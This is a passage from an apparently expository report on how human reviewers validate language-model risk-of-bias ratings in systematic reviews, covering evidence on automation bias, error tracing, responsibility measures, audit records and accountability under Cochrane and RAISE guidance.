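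This result is not a reason for reviewers to leave a model's risk-of-bias answers unchecked. The physicians knew less than the model about these questions, and they were using its help to make their own decisions, not auditing its work. An experienced reviewer with the full trial report and the team's written rules may know considerably more than the model. But the result shows that answering first is not enough by itself, because it gives validators a basis for disagreement only on questions they can answer correctly.

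The order in which the physician and the AI give their opinions may matter less than one would expect. *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians used AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, and physicians working with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

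### Judges and the Public Safety Assessment

Courts provide larger-scale evidence from real decisions. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring tool that helps American judges decide what to do with people after an arrest. It uses age and eight facts about criminal history to estimate the risks that a person will miss a court date, be arrested for a new crime or be arrested for a violent one. A published matrix, which each jurisdiction adapts to its policies, converts the scores into a recommendation, such as release without payment or cash bail. The judge can reject the recommendation.

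These trials show how people treat the output of a fixed procedure when the final decision is theirs. They provide no evidence about errors in a model's answers, because no language model is involved and the facts come from official records. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation, and could calculate it for the other cases as well. The table shows how often the judge's decision differed from the recommendation.

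| Trial | Cases | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, Wisconsin | 1,891 | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Four counties in Utah | 9,855 | 57.7% | 51.7% |

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the interim data behind the Dane County figures, and the Utah figures come from *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). In both places, seeing the recommendation moved only about six decisions in every hundred towards it. Judges in Dane County agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases in which they saw it, but they would have agreed in about 70% anyway. An acceptance rate without a comparison group therefore greatly overstates a recommendation's influence. The same applies to the RobotReviewer study, in which reviewers would have chosen many of the suggested ratings without help.

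The judges departed from the recommendations consistently, but in different directions in the two places. In Dane County, they were more lenient than the matrix. When they saw the recommendations, they rejected 48% of those for cash bail but only 11% of those for release. The Utah judges, who decided from paper files without a hearing, were harsher. Even when they saw the recommendation, they released fewer than three in ten of the people for whom the matrix recommended release.

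It is difficult to establish whether the judges were right to depart from the recommendations, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done if released without it. In Utah, when judges saw a recommendation to release, 14.8% of people given cash bail were later arrested for a new crime, compared with 11.8% of those released without it. The judges may have recognised a risk that the PSA missed, or bail may have made a difference. Imai and colleagues warn that these raw figures cannot show how often judges decide correctly.

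In a randomised comparison of Dane County judges' decisions with and without the PSA recommendation, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendation did not significantly improve how well decisions matched people's later behaviour. The judges also did not reliably override the PSA in the right cases. But their freedom to reject its recommendation was still valuable, because following it automatically would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it.

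The final evaluation of the Dane County trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), also found no benefit. Decisions shifted modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, for example, release without payment fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of the group with the PSA were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27% of the group without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either.

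Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail deterred very few people. They estimate that the judge's decision would change the behavior of only about 5%. A person checking a recommendation can add little if the recommendation contains little information, and neither the person nor the recommendation can improve an outcome that the decision barely affects.

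Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this and other research on algorithmic advice to judges. They found frequent overrides, modest effects and little sign of over-reliance. They cite a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which the recommendations' influence declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report that judges in the trial followed the PSA 70% of the time, but that figure is for judges who had not seen it.

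Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges who could override an algorithm and found that some made better decisions than it did. These judges seemed to use relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances in the case report. Less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. A risk-of-bias validator can gain the same kind of advantage by reading the protocol or registry entry when the model was given only the journal article.

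### Is validation only nominal?

The main evidence that validation is nominal comes from experiments in which people were given wrong advice. Radiologists followed it, explanations did not protect clinicians from it, and physicians caught only a third of a model's errors. Reviewers using risk-of-bias software could easily miss errors too, because they can accept its rating by doing nothing. A judge, by contrast, has to enter a decision even when the matrix has supplied a recommendation.

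But people do not defer to machines in every setting. The judges regularly rejected recommendations, and ROBOTO2's users replaced two answers in five. Reviewers with RobotReviewer's suggestions were almost as accurate as those without them, and the dermatology physicians resisted wrong advice in 92% of cases when its sources did not seem to support it. However, the Dane County trial shows that frequent intervention does not prove good judgement.

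The two bodies of evidence are compatible if the success of validation depends on whether the check makes errors visible. People resisted wrong advice best when they had their own answer and could see that the cited evidence did not support the model's, and worst when the evidence seemed to fit. For the risk-of-bias answers that determine the rating, a sound check would therefore require the validator to answer from the report before seeing the model's answer and to search for text that contradicts it, as well as confirming that the quotation matches. No trial has yet tested this combination with RoB 2, so the case for it is indirect.

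A review team can measure how well its own checks work by planting known errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did, replacing some correct answers with wrong ones before the validator sees them. The team then counts how many planted errors the validator finds and how many correct answers the validator wrongly changes. It removes any remaining planted errors before using the ratings. If a validator finds 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. The planted errors should resemble those the model makes, including some with a genuine quotation that seems to support the wrong answer, because a validator who spots crude mistakes may still miss these.

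## When a judgement is wrong, how can the fault be traced?

Suppose the nasal-spray result appears in a published review with a "high" risk of bias, but an editor who knows the trial expected "some concerns". The rating alone doesn't show whether the model misread the report, the code applied a wrong rule, or a reviewer changed a correct rating without leaving a note. The fix depends on the cause, because a misreading affects one trial, while a wrong rule affects every trial with the same answers, perhaps in every review that used the software.

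Asking the model to explain its answer is not much help, because the explanation is new text and may not describe what led to the original answer. The editor needs the intermediate steps as they stood when the team made the assessment, so the team has to plan from the start to keep them.

### The Glasgow procedure

A University of Glasgow study of AI-supported RoB 2 assessment (2026) includes this planning. The study was apparently done within the university's network meta-analysis (a comparison of several treatments at once) of regional anaesthesia and chronic pain after surgery. The British Journal of Anaesthesia had accepted that review by late March 2026, according to the University of Glasgow's *New Review Accepted for Publication* (2026).

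In the team's initial pilot on four trials, the model tended to answer signalling questions that did not apply, which can lead to a wrong judgement. Suppose a trial has outcome data for nearly everyone, so the answer to question 3.1 is "yes" and Domain 3 is "low". A model that fills in the rest of the form anyway may answer "probably yes" to question 3.4, on whether the missing data probably depended on the true outcome. Under the official rules this answer has no effect, but code that reads it without checking whether the question applies would return "high".

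Not all models do this regularly. In the LogiMed-RoB test, Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 98.9% of conditional questions correctly. But RoB 2 has ten conditional questions for the effect of assignment, so at that rate about one in ten assessed results would contain at least one routing error, if the errors were independent.

The Glasgow team adopted a procedure with five stages: applicability, evidence, default judgement, final judgement and verification. Applicability is checked first, so that nobody looks for an answer to a question that doesn't apply. It cannot be checked just once for the whole form, because whether a question applies depends on earlier answers. If a validator later changes 3.1 from "yes" to "no", question 3.2 now applies and somebody has to answer it.

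Evidence comes before judgement, whereas in TRoB-1 the explanation follows the judgement. The default judgement, which corresponds to the derived judgement, is recorded separately from the final one, so any override is visible. If the default judgement is right and the final one is wrong, the fault lies in the step between them, and nobody needs to reread the trial report to locate it.

The procedure also has stop rules, which halt an assessment instead of letting it continue with a gap. These rules have to come from outside the model, because in the pilot it returned answers even where there was no valid question. Deciding when to stop is difficult. If a report doesn't mention allocation concealment, the assessment can continue, because RoB 2 provides a "no information" answer for that case. But it should stop if a supplement fails to load, because the model would otherwise treat a technical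 problem as a feature of the trial.

Finally, the study bans editing of saved output, so a correction has to be recorded beside the original answer. If a reviewer could overwrite the model's "no" with "probably yes", the record would show "probably yes" as the model's answer. The reviewer's correction would be hidden, and if the new answer was wrong, the model would appear to have made the mistake. Keeping both answers also lets a team measure its own process. Chintalapati and colleagues needed both to report how many of the model's answers ROBOTO2's users replaced.

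Four trials were enough to expose a habit but are too few to reveal rarer faults. A fault that affects one trial in ten would be absent from all four about 66% of the time. A pilot of this size also cannot show how many errors the five stages prevent.

### Working back from the rating

The table lists nine faults that can produce a wrong rating. The last column names the person best placed to prevent each one, who may not be the person who signed the assessment.

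| Fault | Sign that reveals it | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trial result | The outcome, time point or figure in the assessment differs from the one in the meta-analysis | The reviewer who specified the result |
| Missing document | A protocol, registry entry or supplement exists but is not among the files the model received | The reviewer who assembled the documents |
| Broken routing | A question has an answer although earlier answers rule it out, or has none although it applies | The software developer |
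| Unsupported answer | The quotation is not in the report, or does not support the answer | The validator who checked the answer |
| Rules miscopied into code | The official guidance gives a different rating for the same answers | The software developer |
| Silent override | The final rating differs from the derived one and there is no reason on record | The reviewer who changed it, or a developer who made the reason compulsory |
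| Approval without checking | The sign-off came before the validator opened the report, or planted errors went through | The validator, and the team leader who allotted the time |
| Unnoticed model change | A fixed set of test trials gives different answers from a certain date, with the same prompt | Whoever maintains the software |
| Flaw in the published procedure | Every other step holds up, but the rating conflicts with the written guidance or with the purpose of the tool | The developers of RoB 2, or a reviewer who overrides the rating |

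The quickest way to trace a fault is to work backwards from the final rating. Comparing that rating with the derived one takes seconds, and so does running the recorded answers through the official flowchart again. Reading the trial report can take half an hour, so it should wait until these quick checks have narrowed the search.

In the nasal-spray case, suppose the editor finds that the final and derived judgements are both "high", which rules out an override. The flowchart also gives "high" for the recorded answers, so the code is right, at least for this trial. The rating comes from Domain 1, where the answer to question 1.2, on concealment, is "no". The sentence next to that answer is about the independent pharmacy that kept the randomisation list. It may not prove concealment, but it certainly does not support "no". According to the record, the model proposed this answer and the validator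 accepted it.

The editor can now correct the overall rating without settling the right answer to question 1.2. "Probably yes" would make Domain 1 "low", and "no information" would make it "some concerns". The overall rating is normally "some concerns" in either case, because the trial still has no analysis plan on record.

A missing document is harder to recognise as the cause, because every recorded step may be correct. If the model never received the protocol, "no information" is the right answer to a question about the analysis plan, and the quotation check will find nothing wrong. The list of files will show that the protocol is missing. An editor who looks only at the answers would record an error by the model, and the team might change its prompt when it should be searching trial registries.

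A change in the model is easy to confuse with ordinary variation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall judgements often differed between two runs on the same trials, so a single answer that differs between May and June is little evidence that the model has changed. To detect a change, the team needs a fixed set of trials and a record of how much the answers varied before. An unchanged model name doesn't guarantee an unchanged model, since the scores in Simpson and colleagues' tests changed within a month under the same names.

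By contrast, a developer can rule out miscopied rules almost completely. Domain 1 has only 27 distinct combinations of answers, and the five domains, tested separately, have 2,565 in total. A computer can compare all of these with the official rules in a moment, but a person must first work out what those rules are, because the official table of answers for Domain 1 has gaps. Handschuh and colleagues include a similar tool in their rule engine, which runs a drafted rule against known cases and reports which cases newly fail.

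Careless approval is the hardest fault to trace. A sign-off three seconds after the page opened is suspicious, but the validator may have read the trial the day before, and a validator who kept the page open for ten minutes may have been doing something else. Planted errors give better evidence, but they measure a validator's general performance and cannot show what happened with a particular trial.

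The editor should diagnose a flaw in the procedure last, because that diagnosis requires ruling out all the others. One example of such a flaw is the conflict between the Domain 1 algorithm and the written guidance on large baseline imbalances, where a team that followed the algorithm perfectly could publish a rating that the guidance contradicts.

### How much did each factor matter?

The editor found two faults, a wrong answer and a failure to correct it. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives a way to measure how much each factor mattered to an outcome.

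The simplest test of a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. This works for an election won by 6 votes to 5, where any one of the six could have changed the result by voting the other way. It fails for a victory of 11 to 0, because no single vote made a difference and so none would count as a cause. Chockler and Halpern therefore also test each factor under altered circumstances. If five other voters had switched sides, the vote would have been 6 to 5, and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive.

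A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing this factor alone would alter the outcome. In the 11–0 election, k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. In the 6–5 election, k is 0 and each of the six majority voters has a degree of 1. If no set of changes would make the factor decisive, it is not a cause and its degree is 0. The other changes must not alter the outcome while the factor stays the same, because otherwise they, rather than the factor, might account for the difference.

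A trial is rated "high" in Domain 1 if the answers are "probably yes" to 1.1 (random sequence), "no" to 1.2 (concealment) and "yes" to 1.3 (baseline differences that suggest a problem).

| Answer | Other changes needed | Degree of responsibility for "high" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 "probably yes" | No set of changes is enough | 0 |
| 1.2 "no" | None | 1 |
| 1.3 "yes" | One: 1.2 becomes "no information" | 1/2 |

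Changing the answer to 1.2 to "yes" lowers the rating from "high" to "some concerns", so that answer is decisive without any other change. Changing 1.3 alone does not affect the rating, because a "no" to 1.2 gives "high" whatever the other answers are. But if the answer to 1.2 were "no information", the rating would be "high" with a "yes" to 1.3 and "some concerns" with a "no". Because 1.3 becomes decisive after one other change, its degree of responsibility is 1/2. Under the Domain 1 rules, the answer to 1.1 never determines whether the rating is "high" or lower.

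These degrees depend on how the editor describes the outcome. If the editor asks why the rating was not "low", changing answer 1.2 to "yes" is no longer enough, because the baseline differences still give "some concerns". Answers 1.2 and 1.3 then each have a degree of 1/2. An editor should therefore state the trial's correct rating before calculating the degrees.

The measure can show validators which answers a simpler check would miss. Software that changes one answer at a time finds every answer with a degree of 1. It misses an answer with a degree of 1/2, which changes the judgement only if one other answer changes too. Chockler and Halpern prove that the degree is hard to compute in general, but a RoB 2 domain is small enough for software to try every combination.

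### Why the degrees are not shares

The three degrees in the Domain 1 example add up to 1.5, so they are not shares of a fixed total. For a clearer example, suppose the model proposes a wrong answer that determines the rating, and the validator, who would have found the error by reading the report, accepts it. The rating would have been right if the model had answered correctly or if the validator had corrected the answer. Either change would have been enough on its own, so the model's error and the validator's failure each have a degree of 1.

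A second validator who missed the same error would also have a degree of responsibility of 1, provided that either validator could have corrected it alone. Adding people to the chain does not reduce anyone's degree, and the model being fully responsible does not excuse the person who checked it.

If two domains are wrongly rated "high", either is enough to make the overall judgement "high", so correcting only one doesn't change it. Each error has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If all five domains are wrongly rated "high", each error has a degree of 1/5. The degree falls as the number of errors rises, so a low degree doesn't mean the error is minor.

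Chockler and Halpern also apply the measure to fault tolerance. Suppose the model's answer is right. If the validator would not have noticed a mistake, the correct rating depends entirely on the model's answer, which has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the validator would have noticed, the degree is 1/2 even though no correction was needed, because the rating would be wrong only if both the model and the validator failed.

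The result can depend on which facts the analysis includes. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If the analysis includes only the two throws and the broken bottle, each throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree falls to 0.

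Suppose the software wrongly derives "high", and a reviewer who distrusts the software ignores it and enters "high" for a mistaken reason of their own. The reviewer's mistake caused the published rating, although the software's error would have led to the same rating if the reviewer had relied on it. An editor who sees only the two matching ratings would treat both errors as causes. To trace the fault, the editor needs to know which rating the team used.

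*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) presents the ResQu model, which measures human responsibility as the expected share of the outcome that only the human contributed. A validator who accepts everything contributes nothing of their own, so their share would be close to zero. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the same validator's failure to correct a decisive error has a degree of responsibility of 1. ResQu measures how much a person's presence usually changes the results, which is useful for deciding whether a validation step is worth having. Chockler and Halpern's measure applies to one rating that has already gone wrong, and includes what the person could have done but did not.

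There is some evidence that Chockler and Halpern's measure matches how people judge responsibility in groups. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. The measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility to group members better than either a simple counterfactual test or a model based on how far each player's count was from the right number. However, a counting game is very different from a disputed risk-of-bias rating.

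### What the measure leaves out

A degree of 1 does not mean that anyone made a mistake. If a trial failed to conceal its allocation, the correct answer "no" has a degree of 1 for the correct judgement "high". The editor has to find out which answers were wrong before using the degrees to trace fault. The measure applies to events, such as an answer or an approval, so somebody still has to connect each event to a person or organisation.

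The largest omission is what each party knew. Chockler and Halpern account for this with a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations a person considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was. They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

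Suppose a validator knows that 17% of the model's answers are wrong, close to the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and approves a decisive answer without reading the report, which would have revealed any error. The validator's degree of blame for a wrong rating is then 0.17. If the quotation on the screen clashes with the answer so badly that the validator thinks an error is 90% likely, but approves the answer anyway, the degree of blame is 0.9. In both cases, the degree of responsibility is 1 if the answer turns out to be wrong.

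This calculation uses what the validator actually believed, which would favour people who avoid finding out. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame for the patient's death is 0 given what the doctor believed, but high given what the doctor would have known after reading the literature and taking the patient's blood pressure. A validator who never opened the trial report is in a similar position. The formula works with either state of knowledge, so whoever applies it has to choose between them on other grounds.

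It is less obvious what a model "knew". *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) argues that blame should depend on both an AI system's causal effect and the epistemic standards it ought to meet. In risk-of-bias assessment, one such standard might be that each answer follows from the documents the model received. A model that answered "no information" because nobody had supplied the protocol would meet that standard, even if its answer decided the rating.

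Chockler and Halpern also leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them. Under their definition, a validator with 40 assessments to approve by the evening has the same degree of responsibility for a missed error as one with a free week.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), a later review of this work, refines the definition of a cause to allow for normality and typicality, which are known to affect what people call a cause. The flowchart turned the wrong answer into a wrong rating, but few editors would call it the cause, because it did what it always does. A skipped check stands out when the team's rules require one. It may attract less attention if the team routinely skips checks, although it does just as much harm.

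### What the record has to contain

A team that kept only the ratings can do none of this analysis. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), a cross-sectional study in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, found that good reported performance rarely came with safeguards readers could verify. It concludes that evidence synthesis needs clearer reporting standards and stronger safeguards before teams routinely rely on these models.

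Handschuh and colleagues provide a useful basis for such a record. They define five invariants, rules that every combination of a language model and a rule engine should keep:

1. Model text is data. The engine never runs rules or code written by a model without checking them first.
2. Every model answer is a dated observation, stored with its prompt, model and inputs.
3. Rules decide whether a statement counts, which step comes next and when the task is complete.
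4. Evidence decides acceptance. The system may store a model's confidence as a number, but it accepts a statement only on evidence that the rules can verify, such as a quotation that really occurs in the document.
5. Different failures stay separate. The record distinguishes a call that did not succeed, a badly formatted reply, a verdict of "unclear" and a fact that the rules cannot establish either way.

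The fifth invariant is the easiest to overlook in RoB 2, because "no information" seems a natural answer to enter when something goes wrong. Suppose the model does not reply in time to question 1.2 and the software enters "no information". For a trial with a random, concealed sequence and no baseline problem, Domain 1 changes from "low" to "some concerns", and the trial appears badly reported. Readers of the assessment could not tell this failure from a trial report that omitted the information. The same confusion arises if the software enters "no information" for questions that do not apply.

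The second invariant makes it possible to replay an assessment. Handschuh and colleagues' software stores each answer with its date, model and messages, and reuses it if the same request is made again, unless someone asks for a new one. An editor can therefore rerun the rules on the stored answers years later, even if the model is no longer available. A replay shows how the code used an answer, but not why the model gave it.

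Their engine also carries out each request only once per run, and a second attempt must have a new identity. In a risk-of-bias assessment, this would expose a reviewer who repeated a question until the model gave a convenient answer.

The other invariants need some adjustment. RoB 2 allows a person to depart from the algorithm, so "rules decide" holds only up to the derived judgement, and any override must be recorded separately. The quotation check is also weaker here than for contracts or forms. Handschuh and colleagues' software tests whether a quotation occurs word for word in the source and whether the extracted value occurs in the quotation. Only the first test works for a trial report, because an answer such as "probably yes" will hardly ever appear in the sentence that supports it. Software can confirm that the sentence about the pharmacy appears in the report, but a person has to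 decide whether it shows concealment.

For RoB 2, the minimum record has six parts.

| Part of the record | What a reader cannot establish without it |
|---|---|
| The trial result and every source document the model received | Whether the team assessed the right result from complete information |
| The versions of the model, prompt, code and RoB 2 guidance | Which other assessments may contain the same fault |
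| The model's original answers, with quotations | Whether an error began with the model or with a later correction |
| The derived judgement | Whether the final rating follows from the answers |
| Any override and the reason for it | Whether a departure from the algorithm was deliberate |
| The name of the person who checked the assessment, and the date | Who can explain it |

A model can change while keeping the same name, so the record should include the date of each answer and, if the provider supplies one, the exact version identifier. Corrections to individual answers should appear next to the originals, with the name of the person who made them. A validator's name shows only that someone signed, so a team that wants evidence of checking must also record what the validator opened, or plant errors to see whether the validator catches them.

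Keeping such a record by hand would be impractical for a large review. At 22 questions per result, the 49 results that D'Souza and colleagues assessed would involve up to 1,078 answers, and the 860 results in Crocker and colleagues' review would involve up to 18,920. Software can store these answers automatically in small files.

Cochrane already asks teams to deposit their agreed answers in a public repository. A reader can use those answers to recompute every rating and find a miscopied rule or an unreported override. But the answers are agreed after validation, so if one is wrong, the reader cannot tell whether the model proposed it or a reviewer substituted it for a correct one unless the team also deposits the model's original answers.

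## Who answers for the judgement under current guidance and law?

A complete record can show that the model gave a wrong answer about the nasal-spray trial and that a reviewer accepted it, but not who has to explain or correct the published rating. Current guidance in evidence synthesis gives both duties to the review's authors, however much of the work software did. European law on automated decisions also places duties on the companies that produce a score or build a system.

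Those legal rules cover decisions about people, so they do not apply to rating a trial's risk of bias. They are still a useful comparison, because courts and legislators have had to work out when a person's approval of an automated result counts as a real decision.

### The joint position statement

In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which set standards for evidence synthesis, adopted a common position on AI. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, published simultaneously in four journals.

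Under the statement, authors are accountable for the content, methods and findings of their review. They are also accountable for the decision to use AI, for how they use it and for its effect on the review. If an editor questions the nasal-spray rating, an author therefore cannot just answer that the model chose it.

Authors must also justify using AI by showing that the tool is methodologically sound, does not make the conclusions less trustworthy, and suits the particular review. The statement places this decision in the protocol, so a team should have its justification ready before the model rates any trial.

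Authors generally need not report a tool that only improves spelling or grammar, but they should declare any AI that "makes or suggests judgements", and risk-of-bias assessment is one of the statement's examples. A team should therefore declare a model that proposed answers even if a reviewer replaced every one of them.

The statement defines AI broadly enough to include rule-based algorithms. Read literally, the definition covers both the language model and the code that applies the RoB 2 flowcharts. Few authors may think of that code as AI, but reporting it would help readers trace a rule that was copied incorrectly into it.

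The report should give each tool's name, version, date and purpose, the evidence that it works, the steps taken to verify its outputs, its limitations, and any interests the authors have in it. Flemyng and colleagues also ask authors to publish prompts and outputs where practical, which would let readers see the model's original answers.

### RAISE and the duties of each role

The statement rests on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), three papers written by more than 30 people from different organisations. The first gives recommendations for practice, the second covers building and evaluating tools, and the third covers choosing and using them. The newest edition is RAISE 2026. According to *GUEST* (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026), it addresses eight roles, and its list of recommendations has stayed the same across versions.

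The table gives the main duties of four of these roles, as summarised in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* by Thomas and Hair, who co-wrote RAISE.

| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Review authors | Remain ultimately responsible for the review; report AI use; follow ethical, legal and regulatory standards |
| Tool developers | Design and test tools openly; disclose when a tool works best, its limitations and any interests; keep monitoring it |
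| Methodologists | Evaluate tools openly and impartially; develop standards of good practice |
| Organisations that produce reviews | Put clear standards in their policies; support responsible use; monitor how their own teams use AI |

Publisher is another of the roles, and one organisation can hold several. Cochrane, for example, supports review teams, sets their methods and publishes their work. Under the joint statement, editors' practical duty is to specify where authors disclose AI use and which reporting standard they follow.

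These duties differ in force. A journal can reject a review whose authors do not explain their use of AI, but Cochrane cannot compel a software company to publish its test results. Its main leverage is that authors can refuse to use the company's tool. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz advise authors to consider refusing if, for example, nobody can audit the outputs or the developer does not respond to questions. Flemyng reports in *Right tool, right job* that some developers did publish missing information after Cochrane contacted them.

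RAISE calls the procedure for assessing a tool a "responsible handover framework". Authors ask what the tool is for, where its training and test data came from, how well it performs, whether they have the skills to use it, and what its terms and documentation say. Once they have accepted the tool, they answer for what it produces. Hollands, Shemilt and Thomas (2026), in *Rapid Exploratory Maps and their potential role in supporting evidence-to-policy dialogues*, state directly that the people producing such a map, which is a quick AI-assisted survey of research, accept responsibility for its claims and do not share it with the AI tool or its developers.

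"Validation" can cause confusion here because RAISE uses it to mean testing whether a tool performs well enough for a particular review. RAISE calls a person's check of the tool's outputs "verification".

The distinction between checking a tool's outputs and testing the tool matters because RAISE does not always require both. Flemyng explains that the current recommendation for every tool based on a language model is to "proceed with mitigations", meaning authors must either check the outputs or test the tool within their own review. Thomas and Hair list quality assessment, which includes risk of bias, among the tasks that need a test within the review. A team whose test went well could then argue that it need not check every rating.

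But RAISE may be stricter than this for risk of bias. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a summary by a company that sells review software, reports that language models should supplement human appraisal, not replace it, because of a high risk of invented content. Yet according to the same summary, users may either verify all of the ratings or show within the review that the tool is adequate. The company stresses that this is its own interpretation, and it has a commercial interest in the more permissive reading.

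Kitchenham and colleagues are stricter about software engineering, recommending that reviewers use generative AI in risk-of-bias assessment only to check judgements a person has already made. They argue that software engineering has no agreed risk-of-bias tools for its many types of study, and that without them nobody can measure a model's performance consistently. The argument is weaker in medicine, which has RoB 2, although reviewers who use that tool still often disagree.

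### Health agencies and journals

Health technology agencies, which advise on which treatments a health system should pay for, have similar principles. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) expressed caution about AI in its 2024 position statement and emphasised transparency, rigour and human supervision, according to *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*. Canada's Drug Agency drew on NICE's work and encourages AI only where it is appropriate and valuable.

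Much of NICE's evidence comes from companies that want the health service to buy their products, and independent academic groups assess these submissions. According to King's College London, NICE's guidance aims partly to help these groups and NICE's committees understand and critique AI methods. A company that submits a wrong risk-of-bias rating therefore faces reviewers whose job is to find it before the committee decides. A journal's peer reviewers may also find the error, but they seldom have time to reassess each trial.

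Journal rules on authorship lead to the same conclusion as the joint statement. Kitchenham and colleagues drew three common rules from six papers on AI in academic research: humans are accountable for AI use, a person should review all AI-assisted output, and an AI tool cannot be an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says a chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the accuracy and integrity of the work.

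The committee also requires every author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves questions about its accuracy. Authors should be able to identify which co-author is responsible for each part. If one author validated the nasal-spray rating, the others should be able to name that person, but they cannot ignore a query about the rating on the grounds that someone else did the work.

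### One wrong rating

Suppose again that the review wrongly rates the nasal-spray result "high" because a reviewer accepted the model's "no" on allocation concealment.

The authors have the most to do. They must investigate the query, correct the answer, rerun the algorithm and check whether the new rating changes the meta-analysis or the certainty of the evidence. If it does, the conclusions may need changing too. They should also check the disclosure in their methods section. If they wrote that a reviewer had checked every answer against the report, but nobody had opened the report, they have made a false statement about their methods as well as a wrong rating.

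The tool's developer has a different duty. RAISE asks developers to monitor their systems and be open about limitations, so the developer should check whether the model often misreads statements about pharmacies and, if it does, publish that finding. The joint statement does not ask the developer to explain this trial's rating or to warn other teams that used the same version. That omission would matter more if a miscopied rule had caused the error, because other reviews could contain the same error and their authors might never find out.

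RoB 2's developers would not have to act on this error, because the algorithm gave the correct rating for the answer it received. They would have reason to act if the editor had traced the fault to the algorithm itself, such as its conflict with the written guidance on large baseline imbalances. Their closest counterparts in RAISE are methodologists, who develop standards. But authors remain accountable for their ratings even when they follow a flawed algorithm exactly, and RoB 2 allows them to override it.

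The journal has to assess the authors' explanation and publish a correction if the error affects the review. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct and errors, says in its guidelines that a correction is normally enough when a small part of an otherwise reliable article is misleading, and that retraction is for findings that are no longer reliable. One wrong rating would rarely justify retraction, but a faulty rule that changed most of the ratings might.

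### How much checking is enough?

None of these texts specifies how much checking an author must do. Even an author who checked every answer carefully has to explain and correct an error they missed. An editor may also want to know whether the author was careless, but the guidance offers no clear standard for judging that.

In 2025, Cochrane wrote that there was no consensus on what level of correctness authors should aim for when using AI tools, and Flemyng's later article still describes the question as open. Cochrane's CESAR project is now comparing AI tools with traditional methods in about 15 review updates. It will drop any tool that finds fewer than 92% of the data items it should extract, or that makes major errors in more than 3% of them. The project's published thresholds cover screening, data extraction and usability, but not risk of bias.

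A threshold for risk of bias would be harder to set, because it needs a reference judgement that people accept as right. Human reviewers disagree so often that a limit of 3% could exclude them as well as the model.

A test within the review may also save less work than expected. If a team adopted the 3% limit for its domain judgements, it would have to check 99 randomly chosen judgements and find no serious errors to be 95% confident that the tool's true rate of serious error was below 3%. A review with 20 trial results has only 100 domain judgements, so the team would have to check nearly all of them. The approach suits a review with hundreds of results much better.

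The acceptable level of error may also depend on how people use the output. Hollands and colleagues explain that RAISE allows "exploratory and supplementary" use of a tool whose accuracy is not established, such as helping researchers and policymakers decide what a review should cover. They would not accept the same output as the main basis for deciding which research to fund. By the same reasoning, a team could use unchecked ratings to estimate how much work a review will take, but not to decide which trials enter its meta-analysis.

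The guidance is also loose about human oversight, which the joint statement requires. According to Flemyng, authors who take responsibility, justify the tool and report its use have met this requirement, because oversight is essentially the conscious and justified decision to use AI. On this view, a team can have human oversight of its ratings without anyone looking at each one. But someone who reads "with human oversight" in a published review might reasonably assume that a reviewer had compared every rating with the trial report.

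The US National Academies are revising their standards for systematic reviews, so they may have to address these gaps soon. Thomas and Hair proposed that the new standards adopt Cochrane's four expectations of responsibility, rigour, reporting and oversight. That would spread the same principles more widely, but would not determine how much checking they require.

### When a score counts as the decision

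European data protection law has a more developed answer to which step counts as the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as explicit consent. A company could seem to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result, or by supplying a score and leaving another company to act on it.

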